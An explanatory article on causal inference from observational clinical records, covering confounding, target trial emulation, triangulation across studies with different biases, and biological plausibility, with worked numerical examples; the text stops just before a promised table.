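# Triangulating evidence for causal claims from observational clinical data

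## Causal questions in clinical records, and why one study rarely settles them

Causal inference from observational clinical data means trying to learn how a treatment or exposure affects people's health when no investigator assigned it. The data come from health records, insurance claims, disease registries and long-running cohorts. Researchers use them when a randomised trial would be impossible, unethical or too slow. Any one study of this kind can be wrong in a way that cannot be detected from its own data, so researchers use triangulation, which brings together results from approaches that would go wrong for different reasons.

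### What a causal effect is, and what randomisation does

For a patient who might receive a heart transplant, let Y¹ be the outcome with the transplant and Y⁰ the outcome without it, where 1 means death and 0 means survival. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the transplant has an effect on the patient if they differ. Nobody can observe both, so the effect on one person generally cannot be determined. Researchers can hope to estimate the average causal effect in a population, which compares the risk of death if everyone had the transplant, Pr[Y¹ = 1], with the risk if no one did, Pr[Y⁰ = 1].

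*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, illustrates this with twenty members of Zeus's family. Ten would die if all twenty had heart transplants, and ten would die if none did. A causal effect compares the same people under two scenarios, so the average effect here is zero, although the operation would kill six who would otherwise live and save six who would otherwise die. If thirteen of them have the operation, seven of the thirteen die (54%), compared with three of the other seven (43%). This association makes transplants look harmful on average, although they aren't, because it compares two different groups of people, and the sicker relatives may have been the ones who got transplants.

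Assigning treatment by coin flip removes the problem. The two groups then differ only by chance, and in a large trial chance differences even out, even for causes of death that nobody measured or thought of. If the staff had swapped the groups and given the drug to the people meant for placebo, the expected result would be the same. This property, called exchangeability, is why the observed risk among treated people can be used to estimate the risk if everyone took the treatment.

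Often, though, nobody can run the trial. *Target trial emulation*, a guide in the *Journal of Comparative Effectiveness Research*, cites slow recruitment for rare diseases, prohibitive cost and the ethics of randomising as obstacles. Alcohol research faces several at once. To learn how lifelong moderate drinking affects dementia risk, investigators would have to assign teenagers or young adults to drink or abstain, make sure they complied, and wait for decades. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, describe the closest attempt, the Moderate Alcohol and Cardiovascular Health trial, which ended early. Even if completed, it would have followed people aged 50 or over for only ten years, with too few participants to detect effects on most cancers.

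### The data that remain

Researchers use data that other people collected, mostly for other reasons. Electronic health records from clinics and hospitals usually document a patient's other illnesses well, but Gutierrez and colleagues point out that they rarely contain much about social circumstances. They also include only what came up when someone sought care. A person who sees doctors often is more likely to get a diagnosis of dementia than an equally forgetful person who doesn't, and a patient who moves to another health system may disappear from the records.

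Healthcare providers submit insurance claims to get paid. According to Emmott, Nafie and colleagues (2024), in *Real-World Evidence to Support Causal Inference*, the US Food and Drug Administration regards both claims and health records as inherently biased because use of care and payment drive what goes into them. A claim may show that a woman had a mammogram but not what it found. Hernán and Robins (2016) warn in *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial* that the code for breast cancer can mean either a diagnosis or only that a doctor suspected cancer and ordered a test.

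Registries enrol people with a particular disease or procedure and record an agreed list of items, often carefully, but they have no data on causes of illness that are not on the list. Cohort studies recruit volunteers and question or examine them on a schedule. They tend to record social conditions over the life course well, but coexisting illness in little detail. A participant who develops dementia and dies between two assessments may never be recorded as a case.

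### Confounding, in a worked example

Confounding is distortion that arises when the exposure and the outcome share a cause. In clinical data, the form that is hardest to remove is confounding by indication, where the reason for prescribing a drug is itself a cause of the outcome. A course text from the University of California, San Francisco, gives the example of diuretics for high blood pressure in people with diabetes. In a cohort study, patients on diuretics died of cardiovascular disease more often than patients whose blood pressure went untreated, because doctors had been giving the drugs to patients with more severe disease. Randomised trials later showed that diuretics reduce such deaths.

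In this invented example, half of 2,000 patients have severe disease and half have mild disease. The drug cuts the risk of death by a fifth in both groups. Doctors give it to 80% of the patients with severe disease and 20% of those with mild disease.

| Patients | Deaths with drug | Deaths without drug | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, ignoring severity | 264 of 1,000 (26.4%) | 120 of 1,000 (12.0%) | 2.20 |
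| Truly severe | 256 of 800 (32.0%) | 80 of 200 (40.0%) | 0.80 |
| Truly mild | 8 of 200 (4.0%) | 40 of 800 (5.0%) | 0.80 |
| Recorded as severe | 194 of 650 (29.8%) | 70 of 350 (20.0%) | 1.49 |
| Recorded as mild | 70 of 350 (20.0%) | 50 of 650 (7.7%) | 2.60 |

The crude comparison makes a helpful drug appear to more than double the risk of death. Adjusting for severity just means comparing severe cases with severe cases and mild with mild, which recovers the true ratio of 0.80.

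In the last two rows, the chart puts a random quarter of patients in the wrong severity group. As a result, 200 of the 350 treated patients recorded as mild are in fact severe, compared with only 50 of the 650 untreated patients recorded as mild. Averaging risks over the two recorded groups, which are equal in size, gives 24.9% with the drug and 13.8% without, a ratio of 1.80. The drug still wrongly appears harmful, even though the analyst has adjusted for recorded severity. If the chart misclassified only one patient in twenty, the adjusted ratio would be 1.03, and the drug would still show no benefit. A database of two hundred million patients with the original error rate would give 1.80 again, with a very narrow confidence interval.

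### Four other ways to go wrong

Errors in measuring variables other than confounders can also bias a study. Doctors who know that a woman takes hormone therapy may look harder for breast cancer, and will then find more of it among users even if the hormones have no effect on it. This error depends on the treatment, unlike random errors in recording the outcome.

Reverse causation occurs when the disease, or its early stages, affects the exposure. Dementia develops over many years before diagnosis. If early changes in the brain lead some people to drink less, the abstainers in a study of older adults will include people who are already falling ill, and moderate drinking will look protective. Gutierrez and colleagues treat this as a form of confounding, with the early disease as the common cause.

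Selection bias comes from who gets into an analysis and who stays in it. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, use the best-known example, hormone therapy and coronary heart disease. An influential cohort analysis compared women already on hormones with women not taking them and found less heart disease among the users. A randomised trial then found more heart disease among women assigned to start. The cohort analysis was biased because women who were harmed soon after starting therapy were less likely to be in the user group when the analysis began, which left the hardier users. When other investigators compared women in the same cohort who started therapy with women who did not, they found an increased risk similar to the trial's.

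Immortal time bias can arise when an analysis assigns patients to treatment groups based on events after follow-up starts. Consider a comparison of surgery with no surgery for lung cancer in elderly patients. Follow-up starts at diagnosis, but an operation may come months later. If the analyst puts everyone who had surgery within six months into the surgery group, every member of that group must have survived until the operation, while a patient who died waiting counts as a death under "no surgery". The surgery group's survival time then includes up to six months in which its patients could not have died, which biases the comparison in favor of surgery.

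### The causal target and the trial one would have run

Many of these errors begin with a vague question. "The effect of aspirin" has no definite value until someone specifies the treatment and comparison (such as 150 mg by mouth daily for five years versus none), the people and the outcome. The causal target, which the statistical literature calls the estimand, is the exact effect a study estimates, defined by the treatment, comparison, people, outcome, period and scale. The scale can change how large an effect looks. If a drug raises a risk from one in a million to three in a million, the risk ratio is an alarming 3, but the risk difference is 0.000002.

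In target trial emulation, investigators make a causal question precise by writing the protocol of the randomised trial that would answer it. They then follow that protocol as closely as the data allow. Hernán and Robins illustrate this with the effect of hormone therapy on the five-year risk of breast cancer, using a hypothetical insurance claims database.

The analyst first limits eligibility to women within five years of menopause who have no history of cancer and have not used hormones in the previous two years. The analyst may apply only criteria that could have been checked on the day of enrolment. This rules out restricting the study to women who stayed on treatment for a year, because a trial could not identify them at the start.

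The treatment strategies need the detail a clinician would want. One is to start oestrogen plus progestin and continue unless the woman has a blood clot, heart attack or cancer. The other is to take no hormone therapy throughout the study. A woman who starts oestrogen alone follows neither strategy, so the study excludes her.

The imagined trial would assign women to groups at random. The emulation instead groups them by what they did, then adjusts for baseline confounders by matching, weighting or regression to try to make the groups exchangeable. Blinding is impossible, so the imagined trial has to be an open-label trial in ordinary care, with no placebo.

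Time zero is the moment when a woman simultaneously meets the criteria, enters one of the strategies and begins follow-up. It is set automatically in a trial, but an analyst using a database has to choose it, and a woman may qualify continuously from age 51 to 65. The analyst can use a single date, such as the first on which she qualifies, or emulate a series of trials, for example one starting each month, and include her in every trial for which she qualifies.

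Follow-up then runs until breast cancer, death, loss from the database or the end of five years. The outcome is a breast cancer diagnosis, ideally with the codes checked against medical records.

The analysis depends on which effect the researcher wants to estimate. Comparing women who start treatment with women who don't, regardless of what they do later, is similar to an intention-to-treat analysis in a trial. Estimating the effect of sticking to the treatment strategy is harder, because women often stop for reasons related to their prognosis, and the analyst has to adjust for those reasons as they change over time.

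Some strategies, such as "surgery within six months" and "no surgery", look identical at time zero. In such cases, the analyst can assign a copy of each patient to each strategy, stop following a copy once the patient departs from its strategy, and reweight the remaining copies to account for those removed. A patient who dies in month two without surgery correctly counts as a death under both strategies, because the patient had complied with both until then.

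### What emulation repairs and what it leaves

Correcting errors in timing can change a study's result substantially. Hansford and colleagues describe a study of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer that tried several designs. A design with immortal time bias gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, an apparently large benefit, while emulating the design of an existing trial gave 1.12, which was compatible with the trial's finding. In colon cancer, a flawed design gave a hazard ratio of 3.33, suggesting that shorter chemotherapy more than tripled the death rate. Emulation gave 0.96, the same as the trial, but the wide confidence interval (0.43 to 2.14) makes that agreement less convincing. Hansford and colleagues also cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies, in which over three quarters had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned timing.

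Target trial emulation does not remove confounding by factors that nobody recorded. Hubbard, Gatsonis and colleagues (2024), in *"Target Trial Emulation" for Observational Studies*, discuss a well-designed comparison of two Covid-19 vaccines in US veterans. Time zero was the date of the first dose, and the investigators matched recipients on characteristics such as age, sex, race and whether they lived in a city. If the two groups still differed in occupation, and so in exposure to the virus, that difference would bias the result. The risk of bias is probably modest in this comparison because people who get one vaccine resemble those who get the other. It would be much greater in a comparison of vaccinated with unvaccinated people.

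Studies labeled as target trial emulations do not always follow the method. *Design and Implementation of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Ren, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 237 emulations published from 2017 to 2023. Of these, 43.5% did not report at least one of the protocol's seven parts, and 15.2% misused information from after time zero to decide who was eligible, the error the method is meant to prevent. Fewer than a third used statistical methods to assess how an unmeasured confounder might affect the result.

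Cashin, Hansford and colleagues introduced the TARGET statement, a 21-item reporting checklist, in *Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (2025). Under the checklist, investigators should describe each part of the imagined trial and of its emulation separately, state and justify their assumptions about confounding, and avoid phrases like "emulated trial" that might imply randomisation. *PLOS Medicine* now asks new submissions of this type to follow it, as Lumbard (2025) announced in *Raising the bar for causal inference*. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a paper could satisfy all 21 items and still be wrong, and its developers warn against using it to score a study's quality.

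An adjusted estimate from a single observational study could be wrong because the study's own data generally cannot confirm its central assumption, that the recorded variables capture every important common cause of treatment and outcome. Some emulations of randomised trials have matched the trial results closely and others have not. Where no trial exists, a reader cannot tell directly from a single estimate whether it would match one, and repeating the analysis in another database with the same gaps would probably reproduce the same error.

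## What triangulation is, and when agreement between studies counts as evidence

Surveyors use triangulation to calculate distances they cannot easily measure, using measurements taken from two or more places. Researchers studying the causes of disease have a similar problem because they cannot obtain an unbiased estimate of a causal effect. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) defines triangulation in this field as strengthening causal inferences by integrating results from several approaches, each with different main sources of bias that researchers assume to be largely unrelated. If these approaches all give the same answer, either it is right or several unconnected errors happen to have produced the same wrong answer.

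They propose five minimum criteria for researchers to follow:

1. Compare results from at least two approaches, and preferably more, whose main sources of bias are different and unrelated.
2. Make sure that the approaches address the same underlying causal question.
3. Take account of how long people had the exposure in each approach, and when in life they had it.
4. State the main sources of bias in each approach.
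5. State which way each bias would push the result, where possible, and preferably include approaches whose biases push in opposite directions.

An approach can be a study design or a way of analysing data, so researchers can triangulate within a single cohort. The important difference between approaches is the process that produces the bias. Confounding, for example, can affect almost any study, but it arises in different ways. In a cohort study it usually comes from social circumstances and habits that nobody measured well. In a randomised trial it may come from staff who subvert the allocation. In a genetic study it may come from differences between ancestral groups in both their genes and their rates of disease. There is no obvious reason why these three processes should produce the same wrong answer.

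Designs that look different can still have the same weakness. To learn how LDL cholesterol affects coronary heart disease, researchers could use trials of statins, which lower LDL by blocking an enzyme, and studies of people who inherited variants of the gene for that enzyme. If blocking the enzyme also alters heart risk in some other way, such as through other fats in the blood, both analyses will wrongly attribute that effect to LDL. Lawlor and colleagues would instead triangulate the trials with studies of variants that lower LDL by a different mechanism.

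### Replication, meta-analysis and repeated adjustment

In replication, researchers ask the same question again in new data, often with the same design. In a meta-analysis, they pool estimates from similar studies, assuming that all are unbiased and estimate the same effect. Both can reduce random error, but neither removes a bias built into the design. Researchers who triangulate expect some of their estimates to be biased and ask whether the biases could explain the pattern of results. Their conclusion is therefore usually a judgement about whether an effect exists and in which direction, with no single pooled number.

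Lawlor and colleagues also do not count the common practice of running several statistical methods on one dataset as triangulation. An analyst might try regression, then matching on propensity scores (each patient's estimated chance of getting the treatment), then inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. These methods rest on different statistical assumptions, but all of them adjust only for the confounders in the dataset and leave the same unmeasured confounders and measurement errors in place. If their results agree, the shared result is therefore still likely to be confounded.

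The invented drug example in the previous section shows that this kind of agreement can add no evidence. Averaging over the recorded severity groups gave a risk ratio of 1.80, although the true ratio was 0.80. Inverse probability weighting on recorded severity also gives exactly 1.80. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026) explain in *Identification multiplicity across study designs* that the two formulas are the same function of the data, so an analyst who reports both has only one result. Running several methods still helps check the statistical modelling, and Lawlor and colleagues recommend it for that purpose.

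Other researchers define triangulation more loosely. Hammerton and Munafò (2021), in *Causal inference with observational data*, accept triangulation within one family of methods, such as propensity score matching alongside fixed-effects regression, although they consider it most powerful when the methods are fundamentally different. Treur, Lukas and colleagues (2024), in *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions*, also include comparisons between populations and between ways of measuring the same thing. Hammerton and Munafò's example has some merit because fixed-effects regression uses repeated measurements on the same people to remove stable differences between them, including unmeasured ones, which propensity score matching cannot remove. Whether a single fault could have produced both results matters more than whether the comparison is called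 triangulation.

### Blood pressure and coronary heart disease

Lawlor and colleagues apply their criteria to a 2014 analysis by Ference and colleagues. It compared three kinds of evidence on how much a person's risk of coronary heart disease falls if systolic blood pressure, the higher number in a reading, is 10 mmHg lower.

| Approach | Evidence | Average time at lower pressure | Expected bias |
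|---|---|---|---|
| Cohort studies | 61 studies, 958,074 adults | 13.2 years | Exaggerates the benefit |
| Drug trials | 25 trials, 109,797 people | 4.6 years | Exaggerates the benefit |
| Genetic study | 22,223 people with coronary disease, 64,762 without | 54.9 years | Little or none |

The cohort studies probably exaggerate the benefit because people with high blood pressure also tend to differ in body fat and height, which the analyses did not fully adjust for. The trial estimate is too large because Ference and colleagues credited the whole benefit to systolic pressure, when it came from a meta-analysis of lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg or diastolic pressure (the lower number) by 5 mmHg. The genetic study used inherited variants that shift blood pressure throughout life, and when Lawlor and colleagues reanalysed it with newer methods, they found little sign of bias.

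Lower systolic pressure was associated with less coronary disease in the genetic study, the cohorts and the trials. The effect was largest in the genetic study and smallest in the trials. Bias would have produced larger effects in the cohorts and trials than in the genetic study. The order fits the length of exposure, since the trials lasted under five years and the genetic differences lasted a lifetime. Lawlor and colleagues conclude that lower systolic pressure reduces the risk of coronary disease, and that the reduction grows the longer the pressure stays low.

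The evidence for the direction of the effect is strong, although the trials alone might have been enough to establish it. The evidence for the claim about time is weaker. Three estimates can fall in only six orders, so they had a one in six chance of lining up with length of exposure by luck.

Later figures are also closer together. *Genetically Predicted Differences in Systolic Blood Pressure*, a study of Chinese adults, cites trials in which lowering pressure by 5 mmHg cut major vascular events by 10%, and cohort studies in which pressure 20 mmHg lower was associated with a 50% lower risk of death from coronary disease and stroke. If the proportional effect is constant, these are reductions of about 19% and 29% per 10 mmHg. Among genetic studies, *Association between systolic blood pressure and low-density lipoprotein cholesterol* found 29% to 37% higher odds of coronary disease for each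 additional 10 mmHg, equivalent to 22% to 27% lower odds for each 10 mmHg less. *Estimating the Population Benefits of Blood Pressure Lowering*, which used 256 genetic variants, predicted 30.8% less cardiovascular illness. The outcomes differ, so the comparison is rough, but a lifetime of lower pressure doesn't look much more protective here than lower pressure in middle age.

Age is another possible explanation for the original pattern. In the Chinese study, the genetic effect on major vascular events was twice as large in younger people as in older people. The trials it cites showed a similar pattern, with an 18% reduction per 5 mmHg in people under 55 and 9% in those aged 55 to 74, although the difference was not statistically significant. If the people in the genetic study were younger than those in the trials, a larger effect could reflect their age as well as the length of exposure.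 The evidence that effects accumulate over time is stronger for LDL cholesterol. Gutierrez and colleagues report that the effect in trials is roughly 40% of the effect in genetic studies for the same difference in LDL, and that this ratio is fairly stable.

### Biases that push in opposite directions

None of the three approaches to blood pressure had a bias that would be expected to hide a real effect. Lawlor and colleagues' example of breastfeeding and later body mass index illustrates the fifth criterion better. In a British cohort, children breastfed for longer had a lower body mass index. Breastfeeding is more common among affluent and educated women in Britain, so confounding could explain this. In five cohorts from low- and middle-income countries, affluent women were equally or less likely to breastfeed than other women, and breastfeeding was not associated with body mass index.

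In a trial in Belarus, investigators randomised 17,046 mothers to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. The programme greatly changed how mothers fed their babies, but the children's body mass index did not differ between the groups at age 6.5 or 11.5. The most plausible bias is that the programme also encouraged healthier habits in general. That would have made breastfeeding look protective, so it cannot explain why the trial found no difference. A result is more informative when it goes against the expected bias than when it agrees with it.

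### Two parts of an error, and the part that comparison cannot reveal

García Meixide and Ríos Insua put this reasoning into mathematical form. Let θ be the causal effect that researchers want to know. Let ψⱼ be the number that analysis j would give with unlimited data, and let θⱼ be the causal effect that analysis j would correctly estimate if all its assumptions were true. Then

ψⱼ − θ = (ψⱼ − θⱼ) + (θⱼ − θ)

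The term ψⱼ − θⱼ is the identification discrepancy, or bias in the ordinary sense, which arises when the assumptions are false. The term θⱼ − θ is the target difference, which arises when the analysis answers a different question.

Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death by an average of 4 percentage points across all patients, and researchers want to estimate that average. One analysis uses the fact that some doctors prescribe the treatment more readily than others. Even if it works perfectly, it may estimate the effect only in patients whose treatment depends on which doctor they see. If the treatment lowers those patients' risk by 6 points and the analysis estimates 7, the result is 3 points above the average the researchers wanted. Two of those points come from estimating the effect in different patients (the target difference), and 1 comes from bias. Researchers can't observe the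 two parts separately in real data, so when studies disagree, one may be biased, or they may only have estimated effects in different people.

Now suppose that several analyses do share one target, and write bⱼ for the bias of analysis j. The difference between two of them is

ψⱼ − ψₖ = bⱼ − bₖ

Adding the same amount to every analysis's bias leaves the differences between their estimates unchanged. If three analyses show risk reductions of 3, 3 and 4 points, the true reduction could be 3, with errors of 0, 0 and 1, or it could equally be zero, with errors of 3, 3 and 4. Neither comparing the analyses nor using larger samples can distinguish these possibilities. García Meixide and Ríos Insua conclude that agreement is evidence about the assumptions that differ between analyses, not about those they share.

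If analyses with the same target differ by more than chance would allow, at least one must be wrong, but the difference doesn't identify which. To learn about an error the analyses share, researchers need another kind of information, such as a separate study that measures the missing confounder, a trustworthy randomised comparison, or good reason to believe that one analysis can only overstate the effect while another can only understate it. In that last case, the true effect must lie between the two estimates, which is the formal basis for the fifth criterion.

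### How much agreement is worth

A small calculation shows how much the value of agreement between studies depends on whether they share errors. Suppose a researcher gives a claimed effect a 0.2 probability of being real before seeing any studies, so the prior odds are 1 to 4. A study is positive with probability 0.8 if the effect is real and 0.2 if it is not, so a positive result is four times as likely when the effect is real.

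If three studies are positive and their errors are independent, each one multiplies the odds by 4. The odds become ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, which is a probability of 16/17, or 0.94. If one shared bias makes the three studies always agree, the second and third add no evidence, because their results are predictable from the first. The odds become ¼ × 4 = 1, which is a probability of 0.5.

| Evidence | Probability that the effect is real |
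|---|---|
| No studies yet | 0.20 |
| One positive study | 0.50 |
| Three positive studies, independent errors | 0.94 |
| Three positive studies that always agree | 0.50 |
| Three positive studies, 10% chance that they always agree | 0.83 |
| Ten positive studies, 10% chance that they always agree | 0.69 |

The last two rows are for a researcher who thinks the errors are probably independent but allows a 10% chance that a shared bias makes the studies always agree. Allowing for that chance lowers the answer from 0.94 to 0.83. It also makes ten positive studies out of ten less convincing than three out of three. If each study has only an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, ten independent studies would all detect it only about 11% of the time, so ten positive results raise the probability of a shared bias from 10% to 62%.

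A single study with an unrelated weakness can provide more evidence than many repeats that share the same weakness. The three studies that always agree leave the probability that the effect is real at 0.5. One more positive study of the same quality, with an independent error, raises it to 0.8. The added study might instead have a bias that tends to hide the effect, so that it is positive with probability 0.6 if the effect is real but only 0.05 if it is not. A positive result would then raise the probability from 0.5 to 0.92.

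### Whether the biases are unrelated

Triangulation by definition assumes that the biases are largely unrelated. Researchers cannot confirm this from the results, so they have to judge it from what they know about where the data came from. Wolters (2025), in *Triangulation in biomedical research*, points out that a data source that misclassifies the outcome may bias several methods in the same direction. For example, a conventional adjusted analysis, a comparison of siblings and a study of a policy change could share an error if all three rely on the same health records and those records miss dementia in people who rarely see a doctor. Wolters therefore recommends varying the data as well as the methods.

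García Meixide and Ríos Insua suggest recording which assumptions each analysis shares with the others. For example, analyses using different genetic variants may all rely on the same argument that the variants affect the outcome only through the exposure. Two sets of adjustment variables may include the same badly measured confounder. This record will not reveal a problem that nobody has thought of, but it makes it harder to mistake results that share an assumption for independent evidence.

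A sceptic can always say that some unknown bias affects every study, but this is most persuasive when the sceptic can explain how the bias would work. An unidentified fault is unlikely to distort a drug trial, a cohort and a genetic study by similar amounts. Selective publication, however, is a familiar process that could affect all three, because authors and journals may prefer the expected result whatever the design. The investigators can also be a common source of error. Wolters notes that independent teams succeed in replicating findings less often than the original investigators do, and suggests using researchers who are more or less independent for different parts of a project.

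### Whether the studies ask the same question

Comparing populations with different confounders can expose a bias only if the true effect is the same in both. Wolters observes that if the effect might differ, researchers cannot tell whether the results disagree because of bias or because of a real difference between the populations. Applying different methods to one dataset can help, because the population stays the same while the likely biases change.

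Research on alcohol and dementia shows how easily studies of the same topic can end up addressing different questions. Gutierrez and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of cohorts totalling 73,330 people, in which those who drank between 0 and 12.5 grams of alcohol a day had the lowest risk of dementia. A Swedish twin study found no significant difference between light or moderate drinkers and abstainers, while a Finnish one found the lowest risk in light drinkers. Of two genetic studies, one found that the risk of Alzheimer's disease rose steadily with alcohol consumption. The other found no effect on that risk, but did find evidence that drinking brought the disease on earlier.

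These studies differ in their outcomes (any dementia, Alzheimer's disease and age at onset) and in the period of drinking they cover. A cohort participant who reports heavy drinking at enrolment has probably been drinking heavily for years, but investigators rarely measure how many. The genetic results give little support to the idea that moderate drinking protects the brain, but the analysis that tested this may have been too small to detect a benefit.

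Researchers also have to decide how close two results must be to count as agreeing. An imprecise study is compatible with a wide range of results. If one study gives a risk ratio of 0.7 and another gives 1.0 with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.0, the second is compatible with the first, but also with no effect and with serious harm. As Wolters says, proper triangulation needs studies large enough to distinguish a difference in bias from random error.

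### Choosing the evidence before seeing the results

The calculation above assumed that the investigator reported every study. Suppose instead that an investigator runs ten independent analyses and publishes three positive ones. The chance of getting at least three positives is 32% if the effect is not real, and three are almost certain if it is. A reader who knows only that at least three of the ten were positive should give the effect a probability of 0.44, which is less than the 0.5 justified by one honestly reported positive study. A reader who doesn't know about the selection will give it 0.94.

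Investigators who triangulate can choose which results to report and how to explain them. Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of an investigator who tries several negative control outcomes, which the exposure should not affect, and reports only the one that best suits the hypothesis. Lawlor and colleagues' study of blood glucose in pregnancy shows how much room there is in explaining results. Each additional 1 mmol/l in the mother's fasting glucose was associated with a baby about 115 grams heavier in the adjusted cohorts, but more than 300 grams heavier in both a trial and a genetic study. Lawlor and colleagues considered whether glucose matters most in late pregnancy or whether its effect builds up over time, but neither explanation predicted this order of estimates. The effect could still build up over time if the trial had exaggerated it, which they had expected on other grounds,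 and they concluded that the question needed more evidence. A less careful team could make almost any pattern in the three estimates look consistent by adjusting its explanations about bias and length of exposure.

Hammerton and Munafò argue that triangulation should be planned prospectively, with researchers choosing approaches in advance because their weaknesses differ, rather than collecting studies that support a conclusion they have already reached. Treur and colleagues turn this into a seven-step guide. Researchers define the causal question, draw a diagram of the assumed causes, list the available data and choose methods with different biases. They then write down the exact question each method can answer, how each bias would alter the result, and what they expect to find if the effect is real and if it is not.

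Their worked example is a plan to test whether smoking in pregnancy causes depression in the child. It includes an adjusted cohort analysis, two genetic analyses and a comparison with fathers who smoke. A father's smoking cannot act on the child directly in the womb, so if it predicts depression as strongly as the mother's does, confounding is the likely explanation. One of the genetic analyses would also count against the claim if the mother's smoking-related variants predicted depression in the child even when she did not smoke, because the variants would then probably be acting by some route other than smoking in pregnancy.

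A plan can also prevent researchers from misreading a weak result. Treur and colleagues cite a 2024 study by van de Weijer and colleagues, which tested whether longer education improves wellbeing later in life. It compared results from a change in the school leaving age, differences between siblings, and genetic analyses across and within families. The researchers expected the within-family genetic analysis to be too small to reach statistical significance, so they said beforehand that they would look only at whether its result pointed in the same direction as the others. Otherwise, they could have dismissed the analysis as too small if it disagreed and cited it as support if it agreed.

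Treur and colleagues recommend registering the plan publicly before the analysis, including the expected biases and results. This works less well when the data already exist and the team knows from earlier papers roughly what they contain, which is common in this field. Gutierrez and colleagues note that researchers have not yet properly weighed the benefits of preregistering triangulation studies against the drawbacks. Lawlor and colleagues acknowledge that some biases come to light only after the analysis has begun. Investigators may therefore have good reasons to depart from the plan, but readers can judge those reasons only if the original plan is public and the investigators report what they changed.

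## Biological plausibility

Researchers can also look beyond patients' records to what scientists know about how the body works. A patient's wealth or a doctor's reasons for prescribing cannot confound an experiment on cells in a dish. Such evidence is useful for triangulation because its weaknesses differ from those of a cohort study. Its main weakness is that the body has so many interacting parts that people can find a convincing explanation for an effect that doesn't exist.

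Biological plausibility is the degree to which a known or demonstrated mechanism gives reason to expect the claimed effect. A mechanism consists of the parts and processes through which a cause produces its effect, such as the muscle, valves and electrical signals that make the heart pump blood.

### Three meanings of "plausible"

Researchers may call an effect plausible on the basis of very different amounts of evidence. At the least, they have a story that fits current knowledge. For smoking and lung cancer, it might be that soot causes cancer in chimney sweeps and smoke reaches the lungs, so smoking might cause cancer there. Such a story requires no experiment, and a language model can write one for almost any pair of variables.

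Researchers can sometimes show a step in the mechanism by experiment. By 1965, for example, they had isolated substances from cigarette smoke that caused skin cancer in laboratory animals. This makes it more credible that smoking causes lung cancer in humans, but substances that cause cancer in animal skin may not do so in the human lung.

A biological explanation for a causal claim is complete when there is evidence for every step from the exposure to the clinical outcome. For smoking and lung cancer, researchers would have to show that substances in tobacco smoke reach the cells of the airways in the amounts smokers inhale, that they damage the cells' DNA, and that the damaged cells grow into tumours that kill. A paper that describes an association as "biologically plausible" could mean that there is evidence for only one of these steps or for all of them, so readers need to check which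 steps researchers have tested.

### Hill's nine viewpoints

In *The Environment and Disease* (1965), the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill asked when an association justifies inferring causation. He suggested studying the association from nine viewpoints.

| Viewpoint | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? |
| Consistency | Have different people found it in different places, circumstances and times? |
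| Specificity | Is it limited to particular people and particular diseases? |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come before the disease? |
| Biological gradient | Does more exposure go with more disease? |
| Plausibility | Does biological knowledge suggest how the exposure could cause the disease? |
| Coherence | Is a causal interpretation free of serious conflict with known facts about the disease? |
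| Experiment | Does the disease become less common when people reduce the exposure? |
| Analogy | Does a similar exposure have a similar known effect? |

Hill thought plausibility was helpful but said that "we cannot demand" it, because what seems plausible depends on the biological knowledge of the day. He cited a nineteenth-century essayist's example of an absurd inference. In it, a ship's passenger caught typhus and blamed the vermin on the bodies of the sick, which was reasonable because body lice do spread typhus.

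Coherence is a weaker requirement than plausibility. Höfler (2005), in *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, explains that results are plausible if one can imagine a mechanism that would have produced them, and coherent if they fit established theory, assuming that the theory is correct. An association that nobody can explain may still be coherent, because it may not contradict that theory.

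Coherence can also count against a rival explanation. One alternative to the claim that smoking causes lung cancer was that unknown genes both lead people to smoke and give them cancer. Neil Pearce, in *Causal inference and accountability research*, points out that lung cancer rates rose dramatically in the mid-twentieth century, while the genes in a population are fairly stable. The genetic explanation is therefore hard to reconcile with the trend.

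Hill considered none of his viewpoints indispensable, because he knew of true causes that would fail on one or another. Arsenic causes skin cancer in people, but at the time nobody had shown this in any other animal. Contaminated milk spread diseases as different as diphtheria and typhoid, so its effects were not specific. Few people who carry the meningococcus bacterium develop meningitis, so a real cause can have a weak association with its effect. Hill wanted researchers to use the viewpoints to judge whether any other explanation was as likely as cause and effect, but later researchers often turned them into a checklist. Höfler notes that one viewpoint is indispensable, which Hill missed, because in any one person a cause has to come before its effect.

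### Cholera before anyone had found the bacterium

In 1854 the physician John Snow compared cholera deaths among London households supplied by two different water companies. In the opening weeks of the epidemic, there were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied with heavily polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 houses supplied with water free of sewage. Snow concluded that water carried the disease, but many doctors blamed foul air, and he could not show them what in the water was making people ill.

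Robert Koch isolated the cholera bacterium about thirty years after John Snow linked the disease to contaminated water. Hill argued that the lack of this evidence had not really weakened Snow's case, although it had made the case harder to defend against critics. Foul air was a plausible explanation for cholera by the standards of the 1850s, so a rule that causal claims must fit accepted biology would have favored the wrong answer.

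### How finding a mechanism supports a claim

The argument for using mechanistic evidence has three premises:

1. A real effect must have a mechanism.
2. Researchers can recognise that mechanism.
3. Finding it makes the effect more likely to be real.

Most people accept that real effects have mechanisms, though philosophers discuss odd cases, such as a death caused by failing to treat someone, in which no physical process connects the cause to the effect. But a mechanism can exist without anyone knowing about it, as with cholera.

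Mechanisms can be hard to recognise, and researchers can also see one where none exists. A researcher who already knows that a drug's users have less dementia can look for a pathway by which the drug protects the brain. If the users had more dementia, the same researcher could look for a pathway by which the drug harms the brain, and would often find one. Höfler suggests that researchers ask whether they would have trusted their result less if it had conflicted with accepted biology. If the answer is no, they are counting plausibility only when it supports their result.

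Finding a mechanism therefore makes an effect more likely to be real only if researchers find mechanisms more often for real effects than for false ones. The next table uses invented figures and, like the earlier calculation about agreement between studies, starts from a 0.2 probability that the effect is real.

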